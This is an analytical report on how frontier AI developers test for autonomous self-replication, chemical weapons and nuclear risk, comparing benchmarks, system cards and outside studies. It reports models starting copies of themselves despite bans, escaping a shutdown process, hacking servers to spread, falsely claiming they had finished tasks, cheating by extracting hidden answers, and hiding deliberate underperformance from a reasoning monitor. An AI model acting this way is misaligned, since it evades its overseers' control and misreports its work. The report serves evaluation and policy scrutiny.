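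AISI tested seven frontier models. The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of them has a pass@10 of 50%. Pass@10 is a sensible measure of whether a model can ever do something, but it overstates the model's chances on steps where one failed attempt would alert somebody.

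The models did well at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting servers and sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity check that financial companies use on new customers. They also struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, or reported that they had finished when they had done nothing.

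AISI designed the benchmark only to identify models that probably can't replicate because they can't do the component tasks. Doing all the tasks doesn't show that a model can replicate, since it might still fail to put them together.

Almost no later RepliBench scores are public. In spring 2026, TakeoverBench still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, as the top scorer with 68%, and had not been updated in 13 months. AISI has instead published a trend that combines different companies' models, so it can't be used to rank them. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025), success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

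### Outside tests of many companies' models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, ran the same replication test on 18 models from seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model acted as an agent that served users from a cluster of computers, and it had to restore normal response times when requests piled up. The obvious remedy was to start more copies of its own service, though nobody told it to copy itself. In each model's ten trials, the researchers recorded how often it started a copy and how often it went beyond three.

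The lab also forbade some of the models to use any of the cluster's resources. This ban cut the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini started copies from 90% to 20%. When the lab also threatened to shut the model down, the share rose to 30%. The lab attributes this rise to survival pressure, but the difference is a single trial. Claude Sonnet 4 started copies in every trial despite the ban. The lab still calls the model's behaviour conservative, because it never started more than three.

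Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a second scenario in version 1.5 of the same report. An automatic process kept shutting down parts of the agent's service, and the agent had to escape by setting up a separate service that the process would not touch. The report lists newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its replication results cover the 2025 models again, so readers can compare the same models in both scenarios.

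| Model | Exceeded three copies, 2025 scenario | Exceeded three copies, 2026 scenario | Escaped, 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The models' ranking almost reverses between the two scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 looked like one of the most restrained models in the first and one of the least restrained in the second, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B did the opposite. With ten trials, chance can change the results a lot, but not this much. Extra copies are also easier to justify when something keeps shutting them down, so the same count doesn't mean the same thing in both scenarios. Giving every model the same test makes their scores comparable, but doesn't ensure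 that the scores hold in other scenarios.

These scenarios also probably don't test autonomous replication. The proprietary models ran on their developers' servers, so a new "copy" of Claude was another program sending requests to Anthropic. Creating it moved no weights, and Anthropic could cut it off. A competent engineer would also start extra copies of an overloaded service. The results are better evidence of how models treat shared resources than of whether they could escape.

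Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the ability more directly in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They had an agent break into a vulnerable server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The Anthropic and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely available Qwen model.

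| Model | Released | Working copies | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 |

The percentages leave out refusals. Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%, but Opus 4.6's only from 81% to about 73%. Either way, both companies' models improved quickly within a year.

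Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics processor, copied itself in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, researchers gave the model one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model spread to rented machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each copy launched the next attack without human help.

The target servers were easy to break into because each had one planted weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. The test also didn't cover whether a model could earn money or survive attempts to remove it. The test is good evidence that models can now combine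 hacking with copying themselves, but it provides little evidence of how long the copies would last on a defended network.

### What developers measure instead

Developers had begun to downgrade replication before most of these results appeared. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's first framework treated self-replication as a critical risk under model autonomy, but the 2025 revision made it a research category. Google DeepMind's first framework also had a category for autonomy, which the September 2025 version dropped.

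In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, AI research has largely replaced replication and has its own thresholds. The November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement.

There is a reasonable case for this change. A model could speed up AI research inside the company before anyone decides to release it, and each advance might make the next one easier. But a closed model can copy itself only if somebody or something first gets its weights out. Developers can guard against that directly, and RepliBench found that models struggled to get past realistic protections.

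But a model's ability to do AI research is a poor measure of its ability to replicate. A model as small as Qwen3.6-27B is unlikely to reach a threshold for automating research, yet it can already copy itself across poorly protected machines. Small size even helps, because a small model needs less hardware and has less data to transfer. The 2023 definition also had the advantage of covering models whose weights had already leaked, which the newer categories don't cover. Once weights have leaked, the developer's own security no longer matters.

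The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) describes experiments that Anthropic published in October on whether models could spread through insecure household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It released this as separate research, so a developer can take replication seriously without reporting a replication score for its own new model.

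### METR's time horizon

Outside testers also measure autonomy in general, most prominently with METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

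METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time t for a task and the model's 50% horizon is h, the curve gives the chance of success as

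p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% chance only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. Real results are less tidy than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

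The time horizon is useful to developers and their critics because it puts models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies on one scale. It also measures the ability to keep a long piece of work on track, which many risks depend on. METR prioritizes measurements that people will use to assess risks from autonomy.

A long horizon doesn't show that a model can replicate. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and none of their three main subjects involves earning money, passing an identity check or hiding from anyone trying to shut the model down. GPT-5 has a horizon of more than two hours, yet it failed in all 47 of Palisade's counted runs. A long horizon does reflect engineering and hacking skills that replication needs, so a model that has one may still be able to replicate. A short horizon is only weak evidence that a model can't replicate, because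 copying a small model onto an unprotected machine may not be a long task.

The measure is also reaching its limits. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures shortens the horizon, although finding the exploit takes some of the skill that replication would require.

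METR has itself shifted its attention towards AI research. Megan Kinniment, the first author of the 2023 replication tests, is also the first author of its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update assesses how far public models could accelerate AI research and concludes that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

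### Why RepliBench did not become a shared benchmark

RepliBench shared some of the advantages of the Virology Capabilities Test. An outside body with technical expertise built it, and its tasks run on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. But developers have thresholds for the risk that the virology test measures, while Anthropic had already downgraded replication when RepliBench appeared, and OpenAI did so the same year. A replication score would therefore no longer have decided which safeguards a model needed.

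Replication tests are harder to run than sets of questions. A developer can ask a model 322 virology questions with little preparation, but some RepliBench tasks need a network of machines and convincing imitations of outside companies. Measuring METR's time horizon, which also uses agents and long tasks, takes at least one to two weeks per model.

RepliBench probably became less attractive to developers as models improved. A low score lets a developer argue that its model can't replicate, but a high score leaves open whether it can, so the developer would then need a harder, end-to-end test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already well past the halfway mark in early 2025, and a current model would probably score too high for the result to reassure anyone. Researchers have proposed other standards, such as *SOCK* (2025), which sorts models into levels of replication and persistence, but the four companies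 haven't adopted it as a common measure in their cards either.

These reasons are inferences, because the cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.20 don't explain why they leave out RepliBench. AISI tested recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for other risks, so it would be well placed to run the same replication tests on both, but neither company's card gives a score from such tests.

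## How do developers test chemical weapons risk?

Unlike autonomous replication, chemical weapons are still in all four companies' safety frameworks. But each framework groups them with biological weapons, and most of the developers' testing for the combined category is on biology.

OpenAI is the most open about using biological tests as a stand-in for chemical ones. The GPT-6 Astra card lists ten tests for the category, including two that OpenAI is retiring, and all ten are about biology.

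### What each developer tests

Anthropic skipped chemical red-teaming on Opus 5 and pointed instead to its monitoring and blocking classifiers. It had chemists test Mythos 5.1, but all five automated tests were biological and the team exercise was about a crop disease. The evidence on that model's chemical weapons risk therefore came almost entirely from three chemists' ratings.

Two of those three ratings correspond to 3 on Anthropic's scale and the third was 0, so the typical chemist rated the model higher than the typical biologist, who gave it 2. Biology is a cautious stand-in for chemistry only if models look at least as dangerous in biology. In this small panel the model looked more dangerous in chemistry, though three ratings are very weak evidence.

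*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the card, agrees that the model probably can't replace the specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It criticizes Anthropic for having so few chemists judge the model and for disclosing no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although Anthropic gave outsiders access to assess other risks, such as autonomy.

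Anthropic's later cards don't seem to change the pattern much. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests. The passages that thezvi quotes from the November card for Mythos 5.2 describe a team exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals). The rare-earth scenario may have involved some chemistry, but its name alone doesn't show that it concerned weapons.

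Google DeepMind tests chemical risk as part of its CBRN category, using its own open-ended questions, red-teaming and outside testers. These methods provide more kinds of evidence than a multiple-choice test, but nobody else can run the same questions on another company's model. Of the four developers, only xAI reports a public chemistry benchmark.

Testing is thin partly because safeguards are already in place. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once it has the matching protections in place. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers look for risky requests in biology, chemistry and other areas, and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and more than 1,000 hours of internal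 and outside attacks produced no universal way around them. xAI also filters requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

A chemistry test can help a company decide whether a model needs stronger protection, even if the company would block dangerous chemistry requests regardless of the score. Anthropic describes the extra restrictions on Mythos 5.1 as limits on dual-use biology research, so they may not address the risk from a model that has become much better at chemistry.

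### The chemistry part of WMDP

xAI uses a test from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in 2024, partly to study "unlearning", or removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Domain experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them.

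In April 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 answered 90% of the chemistry questions correctly, up from 83% for Grok 4. The human baseline was 43%. Each question has four options, so someone who knows nothing should still get 25%. If people and models either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is

(score − 25%) / 75%

which widens the gap between Grok and the human baseline.

| Who took the chemistry questions | Score | Estimated share known |
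|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Human baseline | 43% | 24% |
| Lowest model in the Beam report | 58.6% | 45% |
| Highest model in the Beam report | 78.2% | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 83% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 90% | 87% |

The correction is rough, because someone who can rule out two options does better than chance without knowing the answer.

The Beam scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which appeared in November and compares several models. If it counts as a system card, the chemistry questions now meet the definition of a shared benchmark, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still don't report scores on them as a measure of weapons risk. The Beam team measured the probability each model assigned to each of the four options and counted the most probable as its answer, so the models couldn't reason in writing first. xAI doesn't describe its prompts or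 settings, the kind of detail developers would report under the proposed reporting standard STREAM. Some of the 12-point gap between Grok 4.20 and the best model in the Beam report could therefore come from differences in how the models were tested.

The questions are also close to saturation. Grok 4.20 has at most 10 points left to gain, and some of those may depend on questions whose answers are disputed. TakeOverBench also reports signs of saturation on its *Chemical weapons development* page. Biology tests have the same problem. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

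Harder questions of the same kind would fix the saturation but still wouldn't measure uplift. *SciHazard* (2026), which proposes a replacement, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall rather than realistic misuse. The Beam report also acknowledges that the chemistry questions don't test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a dangerous-capability test should measure how much risk the model adds beyond the tools a person already has. A model that scores 70% but can work out why an experiment failed may add much more risk than one that scores 90% on questions whose answers are in a library.

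A beginner using a model can also score differently from the model working alone. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, because the novices didn't get the models' best answers. The study used computer-based biology tasks, so the size of the effect may not apply to laboratory chemistry, but it measures uplift, which a WMDP score cannot.

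A low score would not be very reassuring either, because a model could underperform on purpose and seem less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI studied this in the Astra card with 400 WMDP questions, but did not say which subjects they covered. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose. The experiment gives no evidence that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to.

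### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

OpenAI justifies using biology as a proxy by claiming that biological weapons matter more than chemical weapons, and that biological tests indicate what a model could do with chemical weapons. Even if the first claim is true, it doesn't support the second, because the greater importance of biological weapons doesn't make biological tests a good measure of chemical weapons risk.

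How well the proxy works depends on which part of the work a test covers.

| Part of the work | Biological testing that covers it | How much carries over to chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining published research | Expert red-teaming | Most of it |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench | Some: the reasoning is similar, but the techniques and materials differ |
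| Getting past suppliers' checks | DNA synthesis screening test | Very little: the test concerns genetic sequences |
| Designing something new | Tests on proteins, viruses and their hosts | Very little: none asks for a new chemical compound |
| Producing a large quantity | No dedicated automated test | Not tested, and the problem differs because chemicals don't multiply after release |

*It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI evaluation, argues for separate tests for chemical and biological risks. The chemist accepts that the two fields share laboratory techniques and a reliance on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up by doing experiments and struggle to write down, but argues that planning a synthesis, improving a process and scaling it up are distinct skills that biologists may leave out of a joint test. The chemist also doubts that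 questions about a fixed list of dangerous chemicals would be enough, because knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to help someone make it.

A poor proxy is more harmful when it understates a risk than when it overstates one. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, mainly because its biology scores are high. If Astra is weaker in chemistry, OpenAI has applied more protection than it needed, which is fairly harmless. But OpenAI also uses biological tests to conclude that Astra is below the higher "Critical" level. The four current tests for that level cover the shells of harmless viruses, a human protein, the entry of bat coronaviruses into cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Falling short on all four is some evidence that Astra can't design a dangerous new pathogen, but hardly any evidence about new chemical weapons.

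Other OpenAI research can help check whether the two skills improve together. In November 2026, OpenAI released MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug research problems, in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* Models have to reconstruct molecules from drawings, explain experimental results, choose between compounds and predict their properties. The table compares two models' MedChemBench results with their biology scores from the Astra card.

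| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (drug chemistry) | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| Viral shell packaging | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (SecureBio) | 65.9%–66.5% for both models | 65.9%–66.5% for both models |

The chemistry score rose by 25 points, while three of the four biological measures barely changed. The scales differ, so a 25-point rise on one can't be compared directly with a rise of 0.10 on another. Some of the chemistry gain may come from an improved ability to read drawings, and SecureBio found that Astra had improved at reproducing biological AI models from published papers. But someone who followed only the viral shell, coronavirus and pathogen tests would have concluded that the newer model was no better, despite its large improvement in chemistry.

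MedChemBench measures a model's skill at finding medicines, so a high score doesn't mean that the model could help make a weapon. But the benchmark weakens the argument that testing chemistry is impractical. OpenAI already has a set of chemists' problems, a way to grade the answers and results for several models, so it could plausibly build a separate chemical risk test.

The claim about severity is more convincing. A pathogen can spread from person to person, so one release could become a pandemic, while the amount of a chemical that someone makes and releases limits the harm. A commenter on the essay raises this objection. The essay's author largely accepts it, but replies that the case for separate tests doesn't require chemical weapons to be as harmful as a pandemic. Another commenter worries more about targeted killings than mass attacks, and notes that practical laboratory problems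 have held back even determined chemical terrorists. A model might help with those problems.

The greater severity of biological weapons is a good reason to spend most of the testing budget on biology. It would justify spending nothing on chemistry only if chemical tests were very expensive or if biological tests predicted chemical results well. A multiple-choice test is cheap, and even a panel larger than Anthropic's three chemists would cost much less than a trial with dozens of participants. The evidence that biology scores predict chemical ability is weak, particularly for the higher thresholds.

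### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Scale developed the test with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the first subject.

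DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. They are realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, rather than openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% correctly. The best reached about 67%, so the test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Without a score for human chemists, however, it is hard to say how worrying 67% is.

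The test also measures how well models judge risk. Their judgements of how seriously a question could be misused often differed from experts', and they still answered most of the questions they identified as open to misuse. Scale's researchers found that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what they had expected. This matters for Anthropic and xAI, which rely on safeguards, because separate classifiers and filters have to catch more of the dangerous requests if a model's own refusals don't follow the risk.

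*onepot-Bench 0* (2026), another outside chemistry benchmark, separates clean refusals from partial disclosures, in which a model reveals relevant chemistry before it refuses or a safety system cuts it off. A simple count of refusals could record such an answer as a success. The benchmark also uses a geometric mean to penalise models that refuse everything as well as those that refuse nothing. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the hazardous half and 0% on the harmless half, which gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 0.

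Scale says one aim of DualChem is to measure how much a model could help a novice. But DualChem's published accuracy figures measure models' knowledge and answers, so finding out how much novices gain would still require a trial with novices.

Scale keeps DualChem's questions private, so models can't learn the answers from the internet, as they can with WMDP. This also makes DualChem harder for developers to adopt, since a company probably needs Scale's or CAISSI's cooperation to get a score. The cards for Grok 4.20, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 all appeared before DualChem, so none of them reports a result from it. The November cards were the first that could have included one, but the passages on weapons risk that thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card contain no DualChem score.

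## How do developers test nuclear and radiological risk?

Scale AI chose to keep DualChem's questions private, but an equally thorough test about nuclear weapons would have to be private, because governments classify much of what a weapon designer needs to know. A company can write questions only about the unclassified part. Officials with the right clearances can test the rest, but they can't publish the questions and may not be able to tell the company much about the answers.

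Secrecy also makes grading difficult. If a model's answer includes a design detail that isn't in the public literature, a grader without clearance can't tell whether the detail is a real secret or a plausible mistake.

### OpenAI's case for not testing

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework says that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, and that physical barriers include getting specialised equipment and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction). It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI plans to keep researching how such threats might arise and to consult national security bodies on how to assess them. For now, its tiers of weapons capability include concrete examples only for biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI has not defined a level at which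 a model's nuclear knowledge would count as dangerous.

OpenAI can't run a good test because the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret. A worrying result might not matter much because of the physical barriers, since someone with perfect instructions but no fissile material still can't build a bomb. OpenAI also treats the secrecy of the expertise as an obstacle to building the weapon. This argument is weaker, because a capable enough model might reconstruct some of the expertise, and only a tester who knew the secrets could find out whether it had.

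OpenAI tested nuclear knowledge with sets of unclassified questions and reported the results in system cards in 2024 and 2025. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to manage the secret parts of nuclear engineering, but one that answers them all correctly may know no more than a good student. After OpenAI made nuclear risk a research category, the scores could no longer trigger a threshold. Its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has no separate nuclear test.

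### Anthropic's work with the nuclear agency

Anthropic worked with cleared staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The agency then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

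The published results are for a safeguard that came out of this work, a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA had drawn up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff despite the secrecy rules. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts and sent the results to the NNSA to check. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

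These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts made only 3.8% of all labels wrong (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). Nuclear weapons conversations are rare in Claude's real traffic, so false alarms matter much more there than they did in the test. The test was also too small to rule out false alarms. If it had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

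In use, the classifier did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic needed a second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running.

All of this shows only how well Anthropic can spot a dangerous conversation. The NNSA's red-teaming examined how much Claude could contribute to one, but Anthropic's account of the partnership doesn't include the results.

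Anthropic's system cards have also become less informative about radiological and nuclear risks. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had a section on them, and so did the November 2025 card for Opus 4.5. The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 has no such section, and thezvi's account of the weapons tests in that November's card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention nuclear risk either.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research could in principle apply to nuclear weapons, since it extends to weapons development. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below this threshold based on the pace of its own AI research and a comparison of the model with its researchers, which is not evidence about nuclear weapons.

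It isn't clear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An agency spokesperson said in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither side appears to have announced the outcome.

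The break with the government was only partial. An official quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) said in June that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly secure government systems. That exercise was about hacking, so it doesn't show that the nuclear work continued. Anthropic lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the department, but this may mean only that it had finished building the tool.

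### Google DeepMind's red-teaming and xAI's silence

Google DeepMind has published little about its nuclear results, but more than the other three developers. For its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it had experts work through weapons scenarios in stages. Each stage came with a summary of what a person could find using only the internet, and the experts tried to get something more useful from the model.

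For radiological weapons, as for biological and chemical ones, Google found that the model mostly saved time by gathering public information and that its answers lacked workable detail. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that wasn't already on the web. Oddly, the model gave its most usable answers in the most secretive of the four fields, perhaps because the experts asked about stages that the public literature covers well.

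People without security clearances can test a model by comparing its answers with information on the web, because they need to know only what is public. They can notice when the model goes beyond the public record, but they may not be able to tell whether the additional information is correct.

An outside tester also assessed radiological and nuclear risks for Google, and rated the model's potential for malicious misuse as "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. The tester judged that the model's answers were not actionable or complete enough to give significant uplift, which Google considered consistent with its own tests. But Google doesn't name the tester or define the four levels, so a reader can't tell how close "moderate" is to "significant". The tester also gave a single rating for both kinds of weapon, although Google's own experts had found differences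 between them.

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That threshold concerns help for people or groups with low to medium resources, who are the least likely to obtain fissile material. A model could therefore be quite useful to a government with a secret weapons programme and still fall below the threshold.

xAI includes radiological and nuclear weapons in its definition of the risk in the April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, but reports no test of either. It explains that it concentrates on biological weapons because they could probably do the most harm. WMDP, its source of chemistry questions, couldn't have filled the gap, since it has no nuclear part.

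| Developer | Nuclear or radiological testing | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Red-teaming by the NNSA from April 2024; current status unclear | Accuracy of a classifier, but no red-teaming results |
| Google DeepMind | Red-teaming by experts and an outside tester (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | Brief written findings and one "moderate" rating |
| OpenAI | Unclassified questions in 2024 and 2025; no separate test for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Old scores, and reasons why full testing is impractical |
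| xAI | None reported for Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Nothing |

### Radiological weapons are a different case

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction, so its builder needs neither fissile material nor the secrets of warhead design. The best-known type, the radiological dispersal device or "dirty bomb", uses ordinary explosives to spread the material. Hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive sources.

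OpenAI applies its argument to "nuclear and radiological threats", but every reason it gives is about nuclear weapons. Governments keep some radiological information secret, such as how particular sites guard their radioactive sources, but a useful test wouldn't need to include it. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian summary of a BBC story, Anthropic used an ordinary job advert to look for a weapons specialist with knowledge of radiological dispersal devices and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives.

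A better reason to give radiological weapons a low priority is that they would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon or a pandemic. But a radiological attack could still be severe by OpenAI's definition, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. A dirty bomb might kill fewer than 50 people and still cost more than $1 billion if it forced a city to evacuate and decontaminate its business district.

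Companies could test radiological risk much as they test biology and chemistry. Specialists could write one set of questions about realistic problems and share it privately with every developer. The questions would need careful handling, as questions about viruses do.

### Do physical barriers make a public test unnecessary?

The case against a public test is stronger for nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She doubts that even Anthropic's classifier serves a purpose. In remarks the institute published, she calls the company's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so Claude can't reveal nuclear secrets if it wasn't trained on any.

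Khlaaf's argument responds well to the fear that a chatbot will reproduce a secret blueprint. It is less convincing for a model that can reason through physics and engineering problems, because such a model can help with work its training data never described. It could also save a team a lot of time using only public facts. The NNSA could test whether current models can do either to a dangerous degree, but the public has no results to check her claim against.

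The physical barriers also protect less against some governments than against terrorist groups. A terrorist group without fissile material can't do much with a model's advice, but a government that already has enrichment plants has overcome the hardest barrier and might still need expertise. Anthropic describes the NNSA's work as an assessment of nuclear proliferation risks, and "proliferation" usually refers to weapons spreading to more countries.

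The barriers are a good reason to spend more on biological tests than on nuclear ones, and the need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the questions, but neither justifies publishing almost nothing about the results. Even if a lone terrorist can't get hold of plutonium, the public can't tell whether the newest models would save a government's weapons programme a week or several years. The public has to trust unreleased findings for Claude and a one-word rating from an unnamed tester for Gemini 3 Pro. No results have been reported for GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4.20.

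### What a tester could publish without the questions

A public nuclear benchmark is possible when it involves no secrets. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes one that the company and the think tank CSIS released on December 3, 2026, to test how models respond to nuclear policy scenarios. The benchmark doesn't measure help with building weapons, so developers can't use it to fill the gap in their cards.

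For weapons, a government tester could publish a score band for each model and define each step on the scale publicly. It could also give the test date, the model version and whether the safeguards were switched off. Google's "moderate" rating is already such a band, but without the definitions. The NNSA's list of warning signs shows that the agency can turn classified findings into something that people without clearances can use.

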